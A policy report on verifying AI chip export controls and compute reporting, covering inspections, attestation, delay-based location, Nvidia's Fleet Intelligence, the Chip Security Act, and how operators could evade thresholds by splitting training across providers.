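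They argue that operators would hardly notice the extra work, because data centers already replace failed chips, and that BIS could lend out spares in the meantime. That is true if BIS makes only a few requests, but those would reliably detect only large diversions. Suppose BIS asks for ten of a site's 10,000 chips. If 5,000 are gone, at least one request will almost certainly fail. If 1,000 are gone, the chance is about 65%, and if 100 are gone, it is just under 10%. To have a 95% chance of detecting that 100 are gone, BIS would have to request about 295 chips, more than six times as many as the site normally replaces in a year.

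### Attestation

Attestation is a statement that a chip signs with a key built into it. The maker gives each chip a secret key that should never leave it, and keeps a matching public key that anyone can use to check signatures. To test a chip, the verifier sends it a new random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result, which the verifier checks with the public key. A replica cannot make the signature because it lacks the secret key, and a recording of an earlier answer will not match the new number.

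Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors use serial numbers to screen a site quickly and then confirm a chip's identity by switching it on and requesting an attestation. The attestation exposes fakes that a label check would miss. Because a computer can send the requests, the operator can test every working chip instead of a sample.

An attestation does not prove where the chip is, because a chip elsewhere could answer over a network. An inspector in the building can partly solve this problem by connecting test equipment directly to the server. The test also depends on the chip's key staying secret. Operators have physical access to their chips, and CNAS warns that makers do not typically design the security features of commercial chips to resist a well-resourced attacker with that access.

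### Measuring distance by delay

Delay-based location extends attestation by limiting how far away the chip can be. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the random number and measures how long the signed answer takes to arrive. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 km in a millisecond. If the answer comes back after 10 ms, the signal had at most 5 ms for each direction, so the chip must be within about 1,000 km of the server.

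The chip may be much closer than that, since processing takes time and cables rarely run straight. A quick answer is therefore strong evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one does not show that it is far away. Singapore is roughly 2,000 km from Hainan, the nearest large part of China, so an answer to a server in Singapore within 19 ms would imply that the chip was outside China. A server in Bangkok would be only a little over 800 km from the Chinese border, so the answer would have to arrive within about 8 ms to show the same thing. Slow networks will cause false alarms unless there are servers close to the data centers.

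The method costs little. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. For a million chips, the servers would cost $2.50 to $12.50 per chip each year. The signal, called a ping, also contains no information about the chip's work. A rudimentary version of the method already exists for Nvidia's H100.

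An operator can distort the timing by adding delay to hide where a chip is, and unusually fast connections can make a chip seem closer than it is. The verifier can allow for fast connections by assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which raises the 1,000 km limit to 1,500 km. This allowance would not help if an attacker controlled the landmark server or had copied the chip's key. Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of servers near high-risk countries and a registry that ties each chip to a particular site.

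Chips that are switched off, in storage or in transit do not respond, so the method cannot detect a theft before installation. A smuggler could also keep stolen chips off any network that reaches the landmark servers. The verifier would then have to treat a long silence as a reason to investigate, although the chip might only have failed.

Combining checks saves the most work here. If 9,900 of a site's 10,000 chips answer quickly enough, the inspector can look for the other 100 by serial number. That takes about a third as many checks as random sampling, which needs 295 to have a good chance of finding even one of 100 missing chips. It would still be wise to visit a few of the chips that answered, in case someone had found a way to fake the replies.

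### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that concern export agencies, introduced a tool in December 2025 that combines several of these functions. The tool, Fleet Intelligence, uses an agent, a small program that customers install on their servers. The agent monitors the hardware's health, integrity and inventory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. It collects telemetry, or automatic readings from the equipment, which the system combines with network delays to estimate where each GPU, or AI chip, is running.

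Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool is free and open source, and uses cryptography to verify the integrity of GPUs. Not every chip can use the location feature yet. Avellar and Grunewald write that the feature will reportedly appear first on Blackwell, the generation after the H100 and H200, although the early prototype used H100s.

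Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 data center GPUs. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's worldwide estimate, which also includes chips from other makers. Participation was voluntary at first, but Nvidia then reportedly required it of Southeast Asian cloud providers that wanted to become official partners. On November 30, 2026, the company announced that it would require all neoclouds (cloud providers whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool.

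Nvidia will also keep visiting customers itself. But it has not disclosed how it will enforce the new requirement or what penalties it will impose, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. Richard Rudometkin, a vice president of the server seller International Computer Concepts, told Martin that he supported safeguards but worried about slowing honest customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks.

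The requirement leaves gaps because many buyers of AI chips are not neoclouds. A company that buys servers only to pass them on may never install the agent. Missing reports would be revealing only if someone compared the list of chips that report with the list of chips sold. Nvidia is well placed to do this because it knows what it made, but it would have to trace the chips through the server builders and resellers that supply many users.

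### The Megaspeed dispute

Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, is the subject of a dispute over how much Nvidia's own checks can prove. Tom's Hardware reports that the research group C4ADS linked $4.6 billion in hardware purchases to Megaspeed. US and Singaporean authorities have been investigating the company for more than a year over suspected diversion of chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Before he testified to Congress, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended his company's dealings with Megaspeed and said, "we've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one".

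Such a count would be good evidence if Nvidia had confirmed each chip's identity cryptographically and compared the results with everything Megaspeed had bought, but much weaker evidence if Nvidia had only counted labels. The date of the count matters too, since the smuggler in Malaysia had 2,400 real chips in place when they were needed for an inspection. In April, a Malaysian landlord ended Megaspeed's contract and gave its 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another cloud provider. Any Megaspeed chips in that building would have had to move or change hands, so an earlier count would no longer show where they are.

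Huang had also said that Nvidia "repeatedly tested and sampled data centers around the world and found no diversion", according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. By the sampling rule, if Nvidia randomly sampled 295 of 10,000 chips and found them all genuine, it could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 100 were missing, but not that none were. Dan Traficonte, who studies US-China technology competition at Northeastern University, told CBS that chips could have been diverted despite Nvidia's tracking if Megaspeed had sophisticated enough ways around it.

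Huang was more cautious before Congress on December 1, 2026, when he answered House members' questions under oath, behind closed doors, for nearly twelve hours. According to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Huang acknowledged that some American AI chips had been diverted to China but did not specifically say they were Nvidia's (WXXI News, *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security*, 2026). The committee said he refused to answer when asked whether he stood by his earlier denials. In May 2025, he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

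Two days later, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. He said recent reports raised additional questions and he wanted "to get to the bottom of this", according to *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. He also presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect and prevent smuggling.

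None of this establishes that Megaspeed diverted chips, but Nvidia profits from the sales it is checking. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) also records senators asking Huang about his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. An independent auditor would resolve more doubt by repeating the count and publishing the method than Nvidia would by offering further assurances.

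### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking for advanced AI chips exported from the United States. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. This could be a location signal, or periodic audits or inventories at the approved site. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists sworn statements from companies as another option.

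These options differ greatly in strength. A dishonest company can easily sign a false statement, and an announced audit gives it time to prepare. Location signals are the hardest to evade, according to Infobae, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, found them to be the cheapest. The law's effect would therefore depend heavily on which option the Commerce Department chose.

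The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", but had never put it in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this. Still, its decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad makes it harder to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least for newer chips in data centers with network connections.

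By November, the Senate had included the act in its version of the annual defense bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final package, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has done so every year for half a century, so the act was likely to become law.

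### The backdoor objection

Chinese officials object that a chip that reports its location could also contain a backdoor, a hidden way for someone else to read its data or control it. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoor risks in the H20, a less powerful chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited US calls for tracking features on exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or remote "kill switches", and argued that building them in would create weaknesses for hackers to exploit.

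The concern has a precedent in the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency presented as a security device but which had a built-in backdoor that gave government officials access to private data. CNAS cites it as an example of bad design and argues that location checks can work without secret monitoring. A delay measurement only requires the chip to sign a random number and send it back. The reply reveals the chip's identity and its maximum distance from a server. Telemetry from an agent can reveal more, including how heavily an operator uses its chips.

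The Chip Security Act would not give anyone the power to switch off a diverted chip. But Foster plans to propose a stricter law that would require a license to operate an advanced processor and make each chip verify its license before connecting. That would be much closer to the remote control that Chinese officials fear. A foreign operator would also have to trust whoever wrote the chip's software and issued its keys, currently an American company subject to American law. Rival states that wanted to use such checks in an agreement would need a way to inspect the software themselves and run their own landmark servers.

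## How detailed must reports be, how often are they due, and who receives them?

An inspector who checks serial numbers needs a list to check them against. An operator could send a regulator every serial number each night, or a single total each year. More detailed reports are harder to fake, because a dishonest operator has to keep more false statements consistent, but they also take more work to prepare and do more harm if they leak.

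### Six levels of detail

A report can list individual chips or racks (the cabinets that hold servers), or it can give totals for a cluster, a site, a company or a country. Any total hides changes that cancel out within it. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips at each of three sites and moves 500 from one site to another that is not authorized to hold more. The totals for those two sites change, but the company's total is still 30,000.

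| Level | What a true report can reveal | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | The removal or replacement of a particular chip | Undeclared work on listed chips |
| Rack | Chips missing from a particular cabinet | A swap of one chip for another of the same model |
| Cluster | A fall in the cluster's computing power | The removal of old chips when faster ones arrive |
| Site | A move to another site | A move between clusters in the same building |
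| Company | A sale to another company | A move between the company's own sites, even across a border |
| Country | Large exports | A sale to another company in the same country |

The table assumes that the report is true, and a company that has smuggled chips abroad is unlikely to report it. Detailed reports help against such a company mainly because they are easier to check. If a report lists a chip by serial number in rack 14, an inspector can look for it there, and the chip's maker can say whether it ever sold the company that chip. To check a reported total of 30,000 chips, someone would have to count the chips at every site.

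The unit also matters, because a report of total computing power can miss the removal of chips. An operator that removes 1,000 H100s from a cluster and installs 500 chips that are twice as fast will report the same total as before. The verifier can avoid this problem by asking for the number of chips of each model.

### Between two reports

A periodic report usually describes what an operator holds on a particular day. If chips leave the day after one report and return the day before the next, both reports will include them.

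A training run can fit into such a gap. The 10,000 H100s in earlier examples need about 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, so they could complete three runs of that size between quarterly reports and six between half-yearly ones. Moving from quarterly to half-yearly reports also halves the number of chips a diverter needs to complete one run between reports, from about 3,200 to 1,600.

As an alternative to frequent reports, an operator can record every movement on the day it happens but submit the log only twice a year. An accurate log would show that the chips left and came back, although the verifier would learn this after the training had finished. A dishonest operator would have to omit the trip and hope that no carrier, camera or receiving site had recorded it.

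The verifier could also ask for the current inventory on dates chosen at random. If chips are away for 29 days of a 91-day quarter, one random date has a 32% chance of falling while they are away, and four dates have a 78% chance of including at least one such day. The operator would have to answer within a day or two, and someone would have to confirm that the chips were there. Otherwise, the operator could list missing chips as present.

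### American and European rules

The United States briefly required reports on large computing clusters under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power, but not the serial numbers of its chips. The threshold was 10^20 operations per second in a single data center with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, which is about 100,000 H100s at a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP/s each. Developers also had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including who held the weights and how they were protected.

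BIS collected the first answers through a mandatory survey in January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal. The proposal kept the main thresholds but raised the one for connection speed to 300 gigabits per second and no longer required the machines to be in one data center. Companies would notify BIS on the 15th of January, April, July and October, and would include anything planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, and companies would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one.

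A cluster at the threshold could finish a 10^26-operation run in about 29 days. If a company decided on such a run on January 16 and started it at once, training would end in mid-February. The company would notify BIS on April 15 and might not answer detailed questions until mid-May, three months after the run ended. The six-month forecast would normally give BIS earlier warning, but only if companies knew their plans and disclosed them.

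The proposal was also poorly suited to detecting diversion. Its list of reportable activities included acquiring or developing a large cluster, but not moving, shrinking or selling one, although BIS did say that companies would report changes to their earlier answers. BIS wanted to know what American industry could supply for national defense and how safe and secure the models were, so it had less reason to track individual chips.

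President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, according to the legal database CounselStack. A later order, published on GovInfo, required officials to review everything the government had done under the revoked one. BIS had written its proposal to carry out the revoked order, so it no longer had a mandate to finish the proposal.

The Data Center Validated End User program, which lets approved data centers abroad receive American chips without a separate license for each shipment, remains in place. BIS created it in a final rule published in the Federal Register (2024) that October, and CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748*, a copy of the regulations checked in June 2026, still contains the application requirements. The operator must agree to on-site reviews by US officials, and its government must give assurances about safe and secure use. The authorization covers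 specific data centers, and the operator may move chips within the country only to another of its own approved locations, according to BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*.

Export Compliance Daily (2024), a trade publication, says the approved operators' half-yearly reports must describe how the operator uses its computing power and include a current inventory of the items received, showing when they arrived and who received them. Companies that re-export chips to these data centers must also report twice a year on the quantities they sent, so BIS can compare what was sent with what the operator says it has. But if chips left for four months and came back, the two sets of figures might still agree. The operator must also keep inventory logs, which could reveal the absence if the staff recorded it and an inspector asked to see the logs.

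The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to models, not to the chips a company holds. A company that rents 10,000 H100s for a month may therefore have to notify the Commission, while one that owns 100,000 but trains only smaller models does not meet the threshold. The notification would not show that chips had gone missing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the EU relies on developers' own figures and has no independent technical way to verify them, so the notification would not establish how much compute the developer had used either.

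### Thresholds in proposed agreements

Authors of proposed international agreements would set much lower thresholds for hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, of which four give numbers. Three of the four set limits on both hardware and training. They are *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre. The numbers of H100s in parentheses use the same peak rate as before:

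| Proposal | Hardware that needs monitoring or a license | Hardware banned | Training banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s | No figure | Above 10^24 FLOP |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^17 FLOP/s (100 H100s) | 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) | Above 10^27 FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) | 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) | Above 10^27 FLOP |

Aguirre would ban clusters at about the size where the American order began to require reports. At the other extreme is a threshold of 16 H100s, which fit in two ordinary servers and would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. This low threshold leaves a margin for better algorithms and for operators who divide their chips among several small sites.

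A lower threshold means more reports to read. BIS expected at most 15 companies to exceed its thresholds. By contrast, Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide have a capacity above 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. Many of them may contain no AI chips, but a verifier enforcing a 100-chip threshold would need some way to determine which ones those are.

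Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider excluding data centers that have only a few AI chips, after self-reports and inspections confirm their size. These small sites might then file a one-line statement, and only larger ones would submit serial numbers. But Scher and Thiergart warn that a well-resourced state might spread a secret training run over many smaller sites.

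### The case against detail

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA (2024), objected to the burden of BIS's proposal and asked that reports be due once or twice a year and that companies get 60 days to answer questions. BIS had estimated that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 for each of 15 companies. CCIA said this "vastly underestimates" the work but gave no estimate of its own. Even ten times as much work per company would occupy only about two full-time employees, a small expense for a company with 100,000 AI chips. The same forms would be a heavier burden on a university with 100 chips.

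CCIA's concern about secrecy is more persuasive. A competitor who knew how many chips a company had, and when more would arrive, could estimate the size and timing of its next model. The six-month forecasts would make this easier. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and promised to keep it confidential, but proposed that companies send their notices by email. CCIA asked for a more secure method and for published rules on how BIS would protect the data. It also wanted an explicit exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records.

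A leak could help thieves and saboteurs as well as competitors. They could use a register of sites to find where the most chips were, and BIS also planned to ask companies how they protected their training runs and weights. A database of these answers from every large developer would be more useful to an attacker than any one company's records.

Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that future treaties might have to cover some of it. They describe a "transparency-security tradeoff", in which a state believes that the openness needed to prove its compliance would make it less secure. For example, the number of chips at an intelligence agency's data center might reveal the scale of a secret program. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspectors could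 count chips without entering a military base.

Some reports can be less precise and still be useful. Scher and Thiergart note that a chip's location signal could reveal only its general location. An export agency might accept proof that a chip is in Malaysia without knowing which building it is in, but an inspector who wanted to examine the chip in person would need an address.

### Committing to a record without disclosing it

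An operator can also make a detailed record, commit to its contents, and disclose only the parts that a verifier asks to check. This requires a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one digit of the file gives a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash or to work out an unknown file from its hash.

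For a fleet of 10,000 chips, the procedure could work like this:

1. The operator writes one entry per chip, with its serial number, site, rack and date of arrival. It adds a long random number to each entry. Without this number, an outsider could guess likely entries, hash them and look for a match.
2. The operator hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains. Each combined hash also covers the number of entries beneath it.
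3. The operator sends the verifier the final hash and the totals, for example 6,000 chips in one country and 4,000 in another. The verifier records when they arrived.
4. The verifier chooses entry numbers at random. For each, the operator discloses the entry, its random number and the 14 or so other hashes needed to recalculate the final one.
5. If the result matches the hash from step 3, the verifier knows that the operator has not changed the entry since then. An inspector can now look for the chip in the rack that the entry names.

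Under the sampling rule for inspections, a verifier that opens 295 entries, about 3% of the record, would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 100 false ones. The rest of the record would stay secret. The operator must commit to its entries before it learns which ones the verifier will choose, so it cannot prepare correct answers for those chips alone. If it has claimed more entries than it made, it will have nothing to disclose when the verifier chooses the number of a missing entry.

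Daily hashes would stop an operator from rewriting Monday's record after hearing on Friday that an inspector was coming. They would not prove that the record was true when it was hashed. An operator can commit to a false statement that a chip is in rack 14, and only a check of the chip will reveal that it is false.

The procedure also cannot reveal chips that the operator never entered. If the operator lists only 10,000 of its 10,500 chips, even reading the entire record would not reveal the other 500. The final hash would still match, because it depends only on the recorded entries.

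To find the missing entries, the verifier needs a list from someone else. If the chip maker's records show all 10,500 serial numbers sold to this operator, the verifier can pick some at random and ask the operator for the matching entries. About 63 picks would give a 95% chance of including at least one of the 500 missing entries. If the operator keeps its entries in order of serial number, it can show that a number is absent by opening the entries on either side of where it would be. The verifier can then ask what happened to that chip. This would work less well for chips bought secondhand or through a shell company, because the maker's records might name a different owner.

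### Choosing the recipient

The best recipient would have a reason to look for violations, access to the evidence, and enough staff to use it. None of the likely candidates is strong on all three:

| Recipient | Incentive | Access | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Loses sales if it accuses customers | Knows serial numbers and first buyers | Strong technical staff, but no power to search |
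| Regulator | Has a duty to enforce the rules | Can demand records and impose penalties | Limited by its budget |
| Accredited private auditor | May want to please the client who pays | Sees what the client or regulator provides | Can grow with demand |
| International body | Has no chips to sell, but needs its members' support | Depends on states' consent | Someone would have to build it |
| Rival state | Wants to find violations, and perhaps secrets | Has little without consent | Has its own intelligence services |

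For American export controls, BIS has the strongest legal powers, but its resources are small compared with the number of chips it controls. CCIA warned that quarterly reports would also burden BIS, which would have to review large amounts of information quickly. Avellar and Grunewald suggest an online platform where companies upload documents and a language model does much of the review. That would save reading time, but someone would still have to investigate suspicious cases.

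Private auditors could do more of this work. Aarne and Grunewald (2026) argue for using them in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, which Avellar and Grunewald cite for the details of an accreditation system. Auditors accredited by BIS could review documents and inspect data centers without a large increase in government staff. However, they would need some of the shipment details that exporters file with the government, which are open to BIS, customs officials and the Census Bureau but not to the public. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest a secure way for BIS to share relevant filings with auditors.

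An auditor who depends on an operator for future work has a reason to overlook problems. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that one defendant arranged for a "friendly" auditor. BIS could reduce this risk by assigning auditors itself, repeating some of their checks, and withdrawing accreditation from those who missed obvious violations. Operators could pay the fees through a common fund, so no auditor would depend on a particular client.

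International agreements are also difficult because neither side has much reason to trust the other's regulator. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China could each confirm that the other was enforcing the rules at home. Harack and colleagues point out that under some agreements a state would have to both prove its own compliance and check its rivals'. A rival has the strongest motive to examine a report carefully, but is also the recipient most likely to use a list of data centers for spying or choosing targets.

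The recipients do not all need the same information. A national regulator or its auditors could read the full record, while a rival state could receive only the country's total and the final hash. The rival could then choose entries to check by number, and an international inspector could visit those chips and report only whether each one matched its entry. All of them would need to receive the same hash, because otherwise an operator could show its regulator one list and the international inspector another.

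## How can splitting compute into smaller parts defeat a reporting threshold?

Most reporting duties begin at a threshold, so an operator can avoid them by dividing its compute into parts that each stay below that threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and divides the work equally among four cloud providers, so that each supplies 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If each provider compares only its own figure with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, none will report anything, although the whole run is three times the threshold.

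A training run of any size can stay below the reporting threshold at every provider if it is split into enough parts. If the parts are equal, their number must exceed the size of the run divided by the threshold, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would need eleven providers. The developer would still have to notify the European Commission, whose threshold applies to the whole model, but if it gave a false figure, no single provider's records would contradict it.

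When US banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers began to spread payments over several accounts or days to avoid being reported, according to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023). This practice, known as structuring, is now a crime. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls the AI equivalent "compute structuring".

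### Ways to divide the compute

Executive Order 14110 counted only machines in a single data center, so a company with 60,000 H100s at each of two linked sites would have stayed below the order's threshold of about 100,000. Under BIS's later proposal, the two sites would still have counted as separate clusters if the link between them was no faster than 300 gigabits per second (Gbps).

BIS has since adopted a broader definition in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), its November rule on data centers outside the United States that serve companies from China and other restricted countries. Suppliers need a license if they know a data center will give such companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s would exceed this limit. At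 40% utilization, that many chips could do almost 10^25 FLOP in a year.

The limit applies to "linked data centers" as well as single ones. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), a physical or digital network can link data centers if it lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. If one operator ran two sites with 400 H100s each as a unit, it would have to count all 800 chips together. It is less clear whether the same rule applies if two companies own the sites and only the customer's software connects them.

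Dividing the work among providers can defeat a reporting threshold because each provider keeps its own billing records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that these records do not give a total across providers and leave out chips that customers own. Providers can often recognize AI training from power use and network traffic, but less accurately when a customer splits the training among several providers.

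A developer could also rent through subsidiaries with different names. In September 2025, BIS issued a rule that would extend its restrictions on listed companies to foreign affiliates in which they own at least 50%, "individually or in the aggregate" (Lowenstein Sandler, *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities*, 2025). The rule would cover a foreign affiliate if two listed companies each owned 30% of it, but not if they each owned 24%. BIS suspended the rule until November 9, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). The remote-access rule instead covers any affiliate whose ultimate parent is headquartered in a restricted country (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

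National Law Review notes that the text of the remote-access rule doesn't apply to chips in US data centers, because they have not been exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent 700 H100s in Malaysia and another 700 in Texas and stay below the rule's limit.

Buyers can get around a limit that resets each year by spreading purchases across years. Under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a recipient could have imported up to 26.9 million units of processing performance per calendar year without a license, in any number of shipments, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s, so a buyer could have received that many in December and the same number again in January. BIS never enforced this rule and has now repealed it. Training can also stop and restart, because developers regularly save the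 weights, so one provider can continue a run that another began.

### Training one model over slow links

Splitting a run among sites helps an evader only if the sites can train the same model together. In ordinary training, groups of chips each work on a copy of the model with different data and combine their changes after every step. For a model with 72 billion weights at two bytes each, one set of changes is 144 gigabytes. Sending it over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, which many households can get, would take more than three hours. In experiments with smaller models, *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) found that chips with such connections spent only 1% of their time computing.

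A family of methods called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) reduces this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes and start again from a common model. Averaging every 100 steps instead of every step means they send a hundredth as much data. In the same experiments, DiLoCo raised the share of time spent computing to 36% at 100 Mbps and 53% at 200 Mbps, though ordinary training still produced a model that was slightly better at predicting text. Sites can also compress the changes before sending them.

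The largest published run of this kind produced *Covenant-72B* (2026), a model with 72 billion weights. Up to 20 participants at a time trained it over the internet, and at least 70 took part overall. Their chips were computing 94.5% of the time and idle for only 70 seconds in each round of about 21 minutes. The chips that trained INTELLECT-1, an earlier model about a seventh of the size, were idle for 8.3 minutes per round. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, reports that Covenant-72B matched the quality of Meta's Llama 2 70B with substantially less training text.

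Faster links would help with larger models. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) simulated a 70-billion-weight model and found that chips could spend more than 80% of their time computing with links of about 10 Gbps, if each site exchanged data with only one other site at a time. This speed is about a thirtieth of the connection speed in BIS's proposed definition. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) suggests that a developer could use such methods to combine spare computing power from several regions.

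### Practical or only possible?

The four-provider run is probably practical for a skilled developer. Each provider would need about 2,400 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilization, plus some extra to make up for lost efficiency. Researchers have tested well over four copies, although they haven't published a run of this size. Rahman also cites a study by Sevilla and Troynikov, which found that developers could feasibly link 23 large data centers with 4,800 km of fiber.

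Training at many small sites is harder. Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, modeled an evader who keeps every site at or below 16 H100-equivalents, the lowest threshold in any of the proposals. With 100 Mbps connections between sites, the hardware to reach 10^25 FLOP would cost $31 million, about three times as much as in a single cluster. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would cost $3.8 billion, more than a hundred times as much for ten times the compute. The model from that larger run would be only about as good as one from an efficient, centralized run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

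This loss has two main causes. Copies of a model that train separately diverge, and averaging them wastes more work as the number of copies grows. Small sites also lack the memory for a large model, so the evader has to keep training a small one long after the returns have diminished.

These estimates depend on long extrapolations. Rahman based the main efficiency factors on experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion weights, then applied them to up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the European threshold and less than a hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. Its training run was public, so it didn't test whether participants could keep such a project secret. Rahman's evader may take up to two years, which gives employees and investigators more time to expose the project, but he finds that even six months would be enough to pass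 the thresholds.

Large undeclared runs at a few big sites are therefore a practical problem for accounting. Runs split across hundreds of small sites are so far possible only in theory, and an evader would need a strong reason to pay the extra cost.

### Adding the parts together again

Egan and Heim propose that US cloud providers identify customers who use large amounts of compute, as banks must identify theirs. The provider would collect a company's registration details and the names, birth dates and home addresses of its owners. It would also track each customer's chip-hours, which it already knows from billing, and get warnings at perhaps 50% and 80% of the threshold. In the example, each provider has supplied 75% of the threshold by the end, so all four would get the first warning. With seven providers, each share would be 43% and none would get a warning.

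Identification alone would still leave the regulator with four separate names, and it works only if providers take it seriously. Egan and Heim recount that US regulators barely enforced reporting duties on banks from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston, reporting rose sharply, though customers also became more evasive. Financial-crime compliance cost US institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022, but a scheme for compute would cost far less if it covered only a few very large customers.

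Once a regulator knows who the customers are, it can add up compute by beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls a company. If the four customers are subsidiaries of the same parent, their total is 3 × 10^25 and the parent must report it. Under the US definition that Egan and Heim use, a beneficial owner holds at least 25% of a company or exercises substantial control over it. Five partners with 20% each would all fall below 25%, so the regulator would have to find out who exercised substantial control.

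Avellar and Grunewald consider checks of corporate filings moderately effective for revealing hidden owners before a sale, but unsuitable for monitoring customers afterwards. These checks also can't detect independent companies that cooperate by contract. The remote-access rule partly addresses this by taking into account who benefits from the compute. If a company from an unrestricted country trains a model for a Chinese company, the compute counts toward the limit, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Suppliers must also ask data centers how they check their customers. If a supplier sells to a data center that refuses to answer, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a violation.

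Providers could discover a customer who splits compute among them by comparing their records. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act is a precedent from finance. It protects banks from liability when they share information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. Participation is voluntary, and banks must first notify the Treasury's financial-crime agency. A similar law for compute would help in the example only if all four providers joined and at least one became suspicious. The providers might also need protection from competition law, which can restrict what rivals tell each other.

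Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. But four shell companies with different tax numbers would not match, even if they had the same owner. The providers would have to compare owners instead and add up the compute of any owner who appeared on more than one list. A regulator could do this more simply if every provider reported to it directly, but it would then hold all the sensitive records in one place.

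Lowering the threshold makes splitting harder. At 10^24 FLOP, each provider in the example would be far above the limit, and the developer would need at least 31 providers instead of four. Every additional site needs another copy of the model, so efficiency would also fall. Rahman recommends a threshold for memory as well as speed, because memory limits the size of the model that a small site can train.

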